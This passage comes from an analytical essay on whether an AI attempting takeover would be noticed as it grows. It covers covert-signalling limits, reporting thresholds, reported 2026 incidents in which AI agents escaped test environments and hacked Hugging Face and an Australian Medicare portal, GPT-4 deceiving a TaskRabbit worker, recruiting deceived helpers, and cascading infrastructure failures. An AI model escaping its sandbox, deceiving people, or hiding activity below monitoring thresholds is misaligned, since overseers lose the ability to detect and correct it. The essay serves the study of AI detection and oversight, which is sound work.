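An extra $0.2 million is invisible on any single day. If it comes every day, though, the analyst can add the days together. After n days the extra money amounts to $0.2 million × n. The standard deviation of the n-day total has grown only to $1 million × √n, since high days also cancel out low ones. Measured in standard deviations, the extra is

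(0.2 × n) ÷ √n = 0.2 × √n,

which reaches two after 100 days. An analyst who wants to detect half that daily amount needs four times as long.

Extra activity is easier to detect in a large system than the system's size suggests, because it should be compared with the ordinary variation in the total rather than with the total itself. A bank with a hundred times as many payments has a hundred times the turnover, but the standard deviation of its daily total is only ten times as large. An extra $20 million would stand out at the larger bank, although it is just 0.04 percent of a day's business.

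With this kind of threshold, an extra $2 million goes undetected on half the days it occurs, because it only brings the average day up to the analyst's line. Harmless days also cross the line about eight times a year, so an analyst who watches a thousand such totals gets about 23 false alarms a day. Moving the line to four standard deviations cuts that to about one a month, but the extra must then reach $4 million in one day, or $0.2 million a day for 400 days, before it stands out.

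Real payments also rise together on paydays and before holidays, so their total varies more than the formula allows. The 100-day test requires a stable baseline that the analyst knows very precisely. If she believes the bank's business is growing by 5 percent a year when it is growing by 5.3 percent, that error alone averages about $0.2 million a day over the hundred days, as much as the money she is looking for. Adding up the payments is easy, but someone must first decide to add up these particular ones.

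### A theorem about hidden messages

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved a limit of the same kind for radio signals in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. In their model, Alice sends a message to Bob while a warden, Willie, tries to work out whether she is transmitting. Random noise disturbs what Bob and Willie receive. Willie can raise a false alarm, with probability α, or miss a real transmission, with probability β. If he guesses by tossing a coin, α + β = 1, so Alice is well hidden as long as the sum stays close to 1 when he uses what he receives.

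In n uses of a noisy channel, Alice can provably send Bob a number of bits that grows as √n with little chance that Willie, who is monitoring the channel, detects her. If the number of bits grows faster than that, then as n increases either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her or Bob can no longer read the message reliably. Using the channel a hundred times as much therefore lets Alice hide only about ten times as much information.

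The square root comes from how Willie's evidence builds up. Alice's signal adds a power P to the noise power σ² that he would measure anyway. After n measurements, his advantage over a coin toss is at most about

(P ÷ 2σ²) × √(n ÷ 2).

To keep this below a small fixed value, Alice has to reduce P in proportion to 1 ÷ √n. Each use of a weak signal carries information roughly proportional to P, so n uses carry about n × (1 ÷ √n) = √n bits. The same scaling applies to the payments. Without exceeding two standard deviations, at most $2 million can pass through the imaginary bank in one day and $20 million in a hundred days, during which the bank handles $50 billion.

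The result holds for more than one kind of noise. *Covert Communication over Two Types of Additive Noise Channels* (2023) extends it to noise that is correlated from one moment to the next, and *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) notes the same pattern in steganography, the hiding of messages inside images or other files. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves it for channels that carry a limited set of symbols, provided no mixture of the other symbols produces the same output as silence, because an observer couldn't detect such a mixture.

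An AI that is buying servers and hiring people may be able to hide more or less activity than the theorem implies. In Bash and colleagues' model, Willie has advantages that few real observers have: he knows exactly how the noise behaves when Alice is silent, records every use of the channel, and applies the best possible test. Nobody knows what the world's server rentals would look like without a given customer, so a real observer may overlook far more than the theorem allows. But a real observer may also need far less evidence than Willie, because a single recruit who talks can reveal what totals would not show. The theorem also concerns very long use, and the multiplier in front of √n depends on the noise, which nobody has measured for a whole society.

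The theorem does support the weaker conclusion that an actor growing as fast as the system around it will eventually become distinguishable from ordinary variation, if someone keeps records and compares them. Karnofsky's AIs could not build an economy as big as the human one and still pass for a fluctuation in it. An AI can foresee this, but it can't calculate when people will notice, because that depends on who is comparing what.

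### Lines drawn by law

Legal thresholds need no statistics, and anyone can look them up.

| Activity | Line | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Owning shares in an American listed company | more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares | the owner files a public report |
| Paying in or withdrawing cash at an American bank | more than $10,000 in a day | the bank reports it to the Treasury |
| Training a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act | more than 10^25 operations | the developer notifies the European Commission |
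| Training a frontier AI model under California law | more than 10^26 operations | the developer publishes safety information and reports serious incidents |

Crossing such a line can change the result of a familiar action. The patient investor who needed 200 trading days to buy a tenth of a company reaches 5 percent after 100 days and must soon disclose the stake. Other investors then know who is buying, and the square-root law can no longer be relied on to predict the price. This regime change is predictable because the reporting rule fixes in advance where it happens.

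The training run in Karnofsky's example uses 10^30 operations, which is 100,000 times the European threshold and 10,000 times the Californian one. A law-abiding developer would therefore come to the authorities' attention before the first of the 300 million copies started work. But both thresholds measure only training, so the authorities would learn that a powerful model exists, but not how many copies are running or what they are doing.

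Who has to report also matters. Shareholders and developers report on themselves, so the rules for them depend on their honesty. Banks report on their customers, which makes their reports more useful against somebody who is already breaking the law.

Even a fixed threshold can cover more activity over time. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions dates from the early 1970s, and inflation has since reduced its real value by more than four-fifths. Banks now report many transactions that would once have been too small. Cheaper computing has a similar effect on thresholds set at a fixed number of operations, since more developers can afford to cross them each year.

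### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept part of its reserves. Five of them, worth $101 million, went through. One sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, and that money came back after a bank along the way queried the recipient's misspelt name. The other four sent $81 million to the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos.

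The New York Fed held back the remaining orders, worth about $850 million. The word "Jupiter" in a bank branch's address happened to match a name on a sanctions list, which led staff to look more closely. The number of orders and their private recipients also seemed odd for a central bank.

The Fed's main payment system moved around $3 trillion a day at the time. The whole attempted theft was about 0.03 percent of that, so an analyst who watched only the total would have missed it. The orders looked strange compared with what this customer normally did. The theft's size made it more conspicuous, but the thieves' bad luck with a street name had little to do with size. They could have predicted that 35 large orders would raise questions, but hardly that the questions would begin with a street name.

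### More alarms than readers

Growth can also make detection harder, because people have to review the alerts it triggers. In the 2023 fiscal year, American banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports, or about 12,600 a day, with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau of roughly 300 people. They also filed about 21 million reports of large cash transactions that year.

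Police and prosecutors can search these reports, so nobody needs to read them all. But law enforcement doesn't seem to follow up on most of them. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group that wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 banks about their activity in 2017. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of reports. That figure probably understates the system's value, because a report can be useful without a follow-up, for instance when it confirms something the police already know.

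Suppose that every report has a 4 percent chance of a follow-up, independently of the others. If an actor's conduct leads to 50 reports, the chance that the police follow up at least one is

1 − 0.96^50 = 87 percent.

So the actor's own growth still exposes it, even to an overworked police force. But if everyone else's activity grows tenfold and the police hire nobody, the chance that they follow up on any given report drops to 0.4 percent, and the chance that they follow up on at least one drops to 18 percent. To forecast when people will notice it, an AI would need to know its own size, how fast other activity is growing, and how much its observers will spend on reading reports.

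AI companies have a similar problem with their own systems. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produces so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

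One episode from that summer shows that people can notice a large effect and still miss its cause. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* recounts, from OpenAI's own report, that the company's agents had begun to use an internal software service as a message board. Staff noticed the activity in May and blocked the access it relied on, but agents kept finding ways onto the internet. By early July so many agents were using the service that it broke down, and OpenAI rebuilt it. The outage was as clear a signal as any statistical test could have given, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know about the message board, so they didn't understand what the traffic meant.

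Growing use can also make reviewers less careful. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about whether outsiders could detect AI systems that had escaped human control. They found that people check an agent's work less critically as it proves useful. A team of fixed size then has more to review and reviews it less well. They consider outside detection partly feasible. They think the most promising source of evidence is network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the leading models, but many of the most revealing records belong to private companies.

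### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

When Bollinger and colleagues published in June 2026, they knew of no confirmed case on which to test their methods. Several cases came to light within months, all from AI companies' own training and tests. These cases give some idea of how long detection takes.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on July 11 and remained active there until July 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, five days after it began. OpenAI took longer to notice its agents' activity. According to Satter and colleagues, an agent first tried to leave its test environment around July 9, but OpenAI's staff found the traces in their logs only on the weekend of July 18. In a report quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*, OpenAI claims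 that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI made this claim after it knew what to look for.

An intrusion at an Australian government website took much longer to surface. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 54 days later. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on September 10, and staff there saw the message the next day, 84 days after the intrusion.

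The agency's own systems had raised no alarm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The email had gone to a public address for security tips, which staff checked once a day. A minister admitted in Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* that the address tended to attract hoaxes, so here too a useful warning arrived among many useless ones.

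Noticing an intrusion is also easier than establishing its extent. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. On September 28 the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reports on that statement, includes credentials among the things the model had retrieved, but not individual patient records.

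Intrusions during Anthropic's tests also took a long time to surface. At the end of July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April.

These dates show that the larger intrusion was found faster, but with so few cases we can't separate the effect of its size from the effect of how closely each target was watched. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the July attack. That much activity would be easier to spot, but Hugging Face is also a technology company defending the machines its business runs on, while the Australian portal published non-sensitive statistics.

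OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review its earlier training and tests. IT-Online reports that the review identified activity affecting the websites of four Australian agencies, though at one of them the agents apparently retrieved only public material. The calculation with 50 police reports assumed that each had an independent chance of a follow-up, but one conspicuous operation can lead investigators to many quiet ones, including operations that ended weeks before.

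A later incident was allegedly detected much faster. According to IBTimes UK's summary, the complaint California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 describes an agent that escaped from its test environment on September 20. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that no automatic mechanism stopped the run and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the claim. At the average pace of the July attack, an agent could take roughly 300 actions in two hours.

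### The cases nobody has found

All these delays come from incidents that somebody eventually discovered. Suppose people find two of ten intrusions after one week, two after twelve weeks and the other six never. The known cases have an average delay of six and a half weeks, although most of the intrusions stay hidden for longer than twelve. This bias is stronger for recent incidents, because a list compiled in October can include a September intrusion only if somebody found it quickly. The fast detection on September 20 therefore does not show that detection has become faster in general, and a similar escape that week may have gone unnoticed.

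Companies also don't publish every case they know about. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK adds that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

The agents in these incidents were mostly trying to complete tests or answer research questions. None was attempting a takeover, so how long they went undetected is a poor guide to how long a takeover attempt would stay hidden. A larger operation would leave more traces, but an AI that expected to be watched might behave differently from one that was looking for statistics.

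An AI trying to predict its own discovery would have to learn from the same incomplete list. It could estimate when a careful observer would have enough evidence, but the agent in the Medicare portal could not have used such an estimate to foresee that an attack on a different organisation three weeks later would lead OpenAI back to it.

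## Recruiting people in large numbers

A plan that depends on people can be exposed without anyone comparing records, because one of them may talk. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the physicist Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how quickly that risk grows with the number of people. He wanted to show that nobody could have faked the Moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer, but his formula applies to any secret that many people share.

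Suppose that N people know a secret and that each of them has a chance p of giving it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of exposure, so the chance that the secret comes out within t years is

1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

He puts p at about 4 in a million. Over five years, this gives a 5 percent chance of exposure for a group of 2,500 people, 38 percent for 25,000 and 81 percent for 100,000.

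The formula gives odd results for very large groups. Its yearly rate cannot exceed 1, so even if everyone on Earth knew the secret, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a year. Using N × p as the rate fixes this, but for 25,000 people it raises the five-year chance of exposure only from 38 to 40 percent, and the value of p affects the result far more.

### Four in a million

Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets. The first was PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for collecting internet data, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which American public health doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. The third was a scandal over misleading forensic evidence at the FBI. For each, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached one half by the time the secret came out, and solved for p. For PRISM, which involved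 30,000 people and came out after six years, p was 4.09 in a million. The value for Tuskegee was nearly the same. For the FBI case, which involved 500 people and also came out after six years, p was about 60 times as high. Grimes used the lowest value, to be generous to the conspirators.

The 30,000 people were the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about PRISM, p is a hundred times as high, and the largest group that can keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent risk of exposure shrinks from about 2,500 people to 25. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that we can infer very little from the size of an institution about how many people in it know a secret. He also points out that nobody can count the conspiracies that were never exposed. Leaving them out makes p too high, while counting people who knew nothing makes it too low. Grimes admits both problems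 and thinks p is more likely to be too low.

The table shows how much this affects the chance of exposure within five years, using the lowest and highest of his three estimates.

| People who know the secret | Using p from PRISM | Using p from the FBI case |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 percent | 3 percent |
| 250 | 0.5 percent | 26 percent |
| 2,500 | 5 percent | 90 percent |
| 25,000 | 38 percent | 99 percent |
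| 100,000 | 81 percent | 99 percent |

On both estimates, a secret shared by 25 people is fairly safe and one shared by 100,000 will probably come out. With 2,500 people, the plan could be nearly safe or nearly hopeless, depending on which estimate is right, and nobody knows which is. A plan that grows from 25 people to 2,500 becomes harder to predict as well as riskier, and the planners could not tell from years of successful secrecy in the small group which estimate applies.

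The formula also treats leaks as independent. But one arrest may lead to ten confessions, or one frightening event may give a thousand people second thoughts in the same week. If leaks cluster, a group with the same average number of leaks will have more years with no leaks and a few years with many. The years with no leaks are then even weaker evidence about what will happen when the plan becomes large enough to frighten its own members.

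Some leaks also fail to expose a secret. Hagen recalls that in 2006 a technician at the telephone company AT&T described the NSA's access to its data, and that two NSA employees also raised the alarm, without much effect. Snowden succeeded because he brought documents. Grimes's p therefore measures how often somebody reveals a secret and can prove it.

Hagen thinks that the Tuskegee study alone refutes the claim that large conspiracies soon fail. The study ran for 40 years, but Grimes counted only the 25 after penicillin became available because he held that it was not unethical before then. Hagen is right about the dates but overstates what they show, since 6,700 people would have about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years under Grimes's own formula. A bigger problem with the example is that the doctors deceived their patients but hardly tried to hide the study from anyone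 else, and they published their results in medical journals.

The paper also contained a mathematical error. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes's graphs showed the chance that the secret had already come out rising for some years and then falling. The chance can't fall, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. The commenter nmrqip explained in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), posted on the journal's website, that Grimes had put a changing rate into a formula for a constant one. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the rate over time instead. In one of his examples, 5,000 people initially know the secret and half of those remaining die every ten years. The original curve peaked at 12 percent and then fell, while the corrected one levels off at about 30 percent.

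The correction did not change the figures for groups of constant size, so his conclusions still held. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) criticizes the remaining model as a standard probability curve with improbable numbers in it. All three cases come from large American institutions, and two from agencies where secrecy is part of the job. Freelancers hired online by an AI might be much more talkative. The journal's editor replied to similar criticism that three estimates were better than none. That is fair, but the estimates differ by a factor of 60, so they are of little use for planning.

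The corrected formula matters for recruitment because people who leave a job still know what they learned there. Suppose that 1,000 people know about a plan at any one time and that each stays for six months. After five years, 11,000 people will have learned of it. With the PRISM estimate, the chance of exposure over those years is 11 percent, whereas counting only current members would give 2 percent.

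### More people need more direction

Limiting what members know or write down protects a secret, but it makes the group worse at its work. The sociologist Georg Simmel discussed this in a 1906 essay on secret societies. The Druids of Gaul, for example, forbade members to write down their teachings, so each new Druid had to spend years learning them by heart.

In 1993, Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner used testimony to the US Senate to reconstruct who had talked to whom in three price-fixing rings among makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s. They concluded that the need for concealment shaped these networks more than efficiency did. However, the ring for turbines, which were complicated machines built to order, was more centralised than the others because its members had more information to handle. Executives who had dealt directly with more of their fellow conspirators were more likely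 to be found guilty.

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro describes the same problem in terrorist groups. Their leaders can't rely on members to spend money honestly or to use violence only where it helps the cause, so they demand accounts and reports. But police and soldiers can capture these records. In 2007, American forces captured hundreds of the personnel forms that al-Qaeda in Iraq kept on its foreign recruits.

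Growth makes this worse because orders pass through more people. If one person can supervise ten others, ten workers need one supervisor, while 10,000 workers need 1,111 supervisors in four layers. Suppose an order has a 95 percent chance of being passed on correctly at each step. Each worker then has a 95 percent chance of receiving the correct order in the group of ten, but only an 81 percent chance in the group of 10,000. The leader can check what the workers did, but each check produces another report.

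An AI might avoid much of this. Its copies could supervise every recruit directly, and if they share its aims, they have no reason to steal from it or betray it. Al-Qaeda had no supervisors like these. Perhaps no human member would know the purpose, in which case Grimes's N would be zero. But each recruit still has a phone with instructions on it and a payment to explain, so the number of traces grows at least in proportion to the number of recruits. The copies must also coordinate with one another, which can cause problems. OpenAI's agents, for example, overloaded the internal service they were using as a message board.

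### What the recruits know

Grimes's formula covers people who know what a plan is for and could reveal it. In most takeover stories, few of the AI's helpers are in that position. The people who give Sable freelance work think they are dealing with a person, and someone who rents a server for Karnofsky's AIs may believe it is for a trading business. Others might support an AI openly because they like it or expect to benefit if it succeeds. Scale affects deceived recruits and open supporters quite differently from knowing conspirators.

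A deceived recruit can't reveal the plan but can report that something about the job was odd. If an AI employs 10,000 people who believe an innocent explanation, and one in a thousand reports something each year, there will be 50 reports in five years. Even if the police follow up as small a share of these as they do of bank reports, they will probably look into at least one. They will then know about one odd job, not a takeover, but they will have somewhere to start.

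Deceived recruits are also less useful because they will only do work that fits the story they believe. Deception therefore works better for tasks like renting an office than for tasks whose purpose is obvious. If the AI has told thousands of people the same story, one newspaper article exposing it can make thousands of them quit on the same day. An employer with ten deceived workers might lose them one at a time and replace them, so experience with a small group would not reveal the risk of losing thousands at once.

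Supporters of an open movement have no secret to give away, so there is no reason to expect the movement to become more fragile in Grimes's sense as it grows. Growth may even help it recruit, since people like to join something that looks successful, though a larger movement is also easier for opponents to identify.

### Saboteurs hired online

Since invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has recruited amateurs over the internet to commit arson, vandalism and other sabotage in Europe, according to Western officials. The Kremlin denies it. The campaign is probably the best recent evidence on what happens when an organisation hires many strangers for secret work.

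The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch think tank, and the policy institute GLOBSEC count hybrid warfare operations in Europe since 2022 that are linked to Russia. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) puts the total at 151, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). The Insider reports that the previous total, from September 2025, was 110, and that the number of identified perpetrators has since risen from 131 to 172. ICCT counts only cases that it can confidently attribute to Russia, often long after the event, so the true number is probably higher. Because of that delay, the rise also partly reflects the progress of investigations.

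The first 131 perpetrators were about 30 years old on average, and at least 35 had a criminal past, according to the German broadcaster DW. Most were poor Russian speakers from former Soviet countries. Recruiters found them mainly online, especially on the messaging app Telegram, and paid anything from a few euros for graffiti to large sums for attempted attacks on infrastructure. Such people join for money rather than ideology, as Euractiv's *How money drives Russia’s sabotage campaign in Europe* (2026) also stresses. Some did not know they were working for Russia, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

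An Estonian defence expert, quoted in OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, calls this method "trash fishing". Few people accept, but making the offers costs almost nothing. Scale seems to help an AI most here. If one person in a thousand says yes, a human recruiter may give up before finding anyone, while an AI with many copies could approach a million people and find a thousand. However, the other 999,000 would also have seen the offer, and could report it even if it didn't reveal what the work was for. If it did, Grimes's N would include all of them.

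The campaign grew quickly at first, from 12 acts of arson and serious sabotage in 2023 to 34 in 2024, according to the British radio station Fosse 107. But the amateurs have been unreliable. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) reports that European security services believe using them lets Russian intelligence operate at a larger scale for less money, but that the loss of competence cancels out these gains. The discovery of one group of British recruits also helped these services map a wider network, much as the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI back to the Medicare portal. In October 2025 a British court sentenced Dylan Earl to 17 years in prison. He had organised an arson attack on a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine.

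In May 2026, Poland's internal security service reported that Russia was moving from individual recruits to "professional" networks. This shift would make sense if amateurs had proved good enough for small attacks but not for larger ones. But the report is one government's account of an enemy's decisions, and Russia may have changed its methods for other reasons, such as arrests.

These arrests do Russia little harm. The organisers are mostly out of reach on Russian territory, and the campaign continues even though all of Europe knows about it. For an AI hiding on rented servers, a single arrest could be much more serious if it led investigators to the machines. Russia can tolerate careless recruits because it already has a headquarters that nobody dares to attack, which Karnofsky's AIs would still have to acquire.

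An AI can hire strangers without a spy agency's contacts. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers helped the model carry out the exchange. Since February 2026, a site called RentAHuman has let AI agents book people for physical tasks.

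Hiring sites make the first hire easy, but the company running a site sees all the jobs that pass through it. Although one errand looks ordinary, ten thousand from related accounts make the AI one of the site's largest customers, and staff have commercial reasons to get to know such customers. The AI can spread its jobs over several sites, but it then depends on more companies, any of which can change its rules or close an account.

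### Winning people over

Open support requires persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI persuades people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers came mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

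The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the first two experiments, no individual human outperformed the AI by a statistically significant margin.

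Coaching did not help the debaters much, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's advantage disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

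In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among those who answered about policy, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original one.

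So the study is good evidence that AI can change a stranger's answer in one conversation, but rather poor evidence that it can win lasting loyalty. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller sacrifice than risking prison or following a leader for years, as Napoleon's soldiers did. The participants had signed up for a paid study, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people would close the chat. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate, so an AI may have to keep talking to its supporters just to keep them.

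The experiment also measured persuasion at a scale too small to provoke a response from opponents. Each conversation was too small to affect British politics, and no rival AI spoke to the same person the next day. An AI that held fifty million such conversations would change the debate it was trying to win, because opponents would notice and start their own. It would be like a buyer large enough to move the price, and it could predict little about the result from the 12.9 points measured in the experiment.

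Supporters also recruit other supporters, which can help a movement grow but makes its size harder to forecast. Suppose that an AI recruits 100,000 people a month and that 20 percent of its supporters leave each month. The movement levels off at 500,000, when losses equal gains. If every hundred supporters also bring in 15 new ones a month, the net loss is only 5 percent and the movement levels off at 2 million. If they bring in 19, it levels off at 10 million, and at 20 or more it keeps growing until it runs short of people to convince. Someone running a small trial could easily mistake a rate of 15 for 19, and crowds can also change their behavior suddenly for reasons that average rates don't reflect.

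Even a large following may not do what the AI wants. The users who campaigned for ChatGPT-4o wanted a familiar chatbot back, and there is no sign that they would have helped it do anything else.

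## Disabling or controlling infrastructure

An AI that can't rely on followers might try to take over power grids, ports and payment systems instead, because machines have no loyalties. Taking over a system can mean entering it by gaining access to its computers, disabling it, or keeping it running under the AI's control. The OpenAI agent that got into the Australian Medicare portal had entered a system, but that didn't enable it to run the country's health insurance.

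### Three aims that scale differently

Whether an AI that can break into one facility can break into many depends on how similar the facilities are. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of getting into any one of 1,000 power stations. If every station has different equipment and the chances are independent, the AI will probably get into between 81 and 119 of them. If all the stations run the same software with the same flaw, it will get into all of them or none. The average is 100 either way, but only with shared software does success at one station make success at the others almost certain. Real utilities fall in between, because their machinery differs from plant to plant but many of them use the same operating systems and security programs.

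Disabling a station takes much less than running it. Suppose that it works only if a hundred things go right every day, and that a newcomer gets each of them right 99 percent of the time. The chance that the station runs all day is

0.99^100 = 37 percent,

and the chance that it runs all week is less than one in a thousand. Anyone who wants to stop it needs only one of the hundred things to go wrong. Real plants have spare parts and safety margins, which make them more forgiving than this. But an intruder must also run the plant while its owners try to get it back, with staff who can walk out or pull the plug.

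### Reach without control

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the computers crashed because the update supplied 21 input fields and the company's program expected 20. The company had sent four updates of the same kind since March without trouble.

According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but the percentage understates the disruption because CrowdStrike's customers included many companies that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed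 operations.

The correction protected machines that had not yet received the faulty update. CrowdStrike's workaround for the others required someone to repair each device by hand, according to CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage*. At fifteen minutes per repair, fixing 8.5 million devices would take a thousand people about a year. But the customers had far more than a thousand technicians. CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online* reported that more than 97 percent of CrowdStrike's programs were online again by the following Wednesday evening. About 99 percent were online by July 29.

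These percentages overstate the recovery because they include computers that never crashed. If a third of the computers had crashed, a figure of 97 percent would mean that one in eleven of those was still down. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies lost more than $5 billion, according to CBS News.

CrowdStrike stopped millions of computers by mistake, so that outage may be a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker could achieve. Russian military intelligence, by contrast, released the malicious program NotPetya on June 27, 2017, to cripple Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. The program also reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post by three Federal Reserve economists, puts the total damage at about $10 billion.

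The same economists, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), traced NotPetya's damage through supply chains in *Pirates without Borders*. They identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the malware hit directly, with total reported losses of about $1.8 billion. The drug maker Merck alone lost $670 million, and the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The eight companies' customers lost about $7.3 billion, four times as much, and those with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

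However, Crosignani and colleagues found no significant losses among the eight companies' suppliers or among their customers' own customers. The damage therefore mostly stopped one step down the supply chain. One reason may be that NotPetya had not disrupted the customers' banks. The customers drew on their credit lines and did not have to cut investment or jobs.

The economists call the spread beyond Ukraine inadvertent. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" in 2018, which leaves open whether the planners misjudged how far it would spread or didn't care. Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, reported on the day of the attack that its servers had been attacked too, which the planners presumably didn't intend.

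### How a cascade works

In a power grid, a failure can spread without any shared software, because the parts share a load. Suppose five identical lines carry electricity into a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). If the city uses 380 MW, each line carries 76. When a falling tree takes out one line, the other four carry 95 each and the lights stay on. If a second line fails before a crew has repaired the first, the remaining three have to carry 127 each. Protective devices disconnect overloaded lines to prevent damage. Once they disconnect one of the three, the last two have to carry 190 each, and the devices disconnect those too.

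Grid operators try to prevent this by following the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid can lose any one of its N elements without losing another. In the example, the city complies as long as it uses no more than 400 MW. If a falling tree takes out one line while the city is using 399 MW, the other four keep working, but at 401 MW they fail too. The threshold is abrupt, but anyone who knows the capacity of the lines can calculate it.

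In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) counts the Italian blackout of 2003 among these line-tripping cascades. Voltage can cause a different kind of cascade. Transmission lines that carry little power push the voltage up. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth through the grid without doing any work. If the voltage still gets too high, protective devices disconnect generators to prevent damage. A disconnected generator no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises further and reaches the limits of other generators.

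### The Iberian blackout

A voltage cascade of this kind blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, which published a 472-page final report in March 2026. The timetable below draws on ENTSO-E's presentation of the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and on detailed summaries by Power Magazine (*Anatomy of a Blackout*, 2026) and Digital Substation.

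| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in two episodes, which operators in Spain and France damp down |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise in many places, while large solar and wind plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, cutting off 727 MW |
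| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces disconnect, cutting off 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
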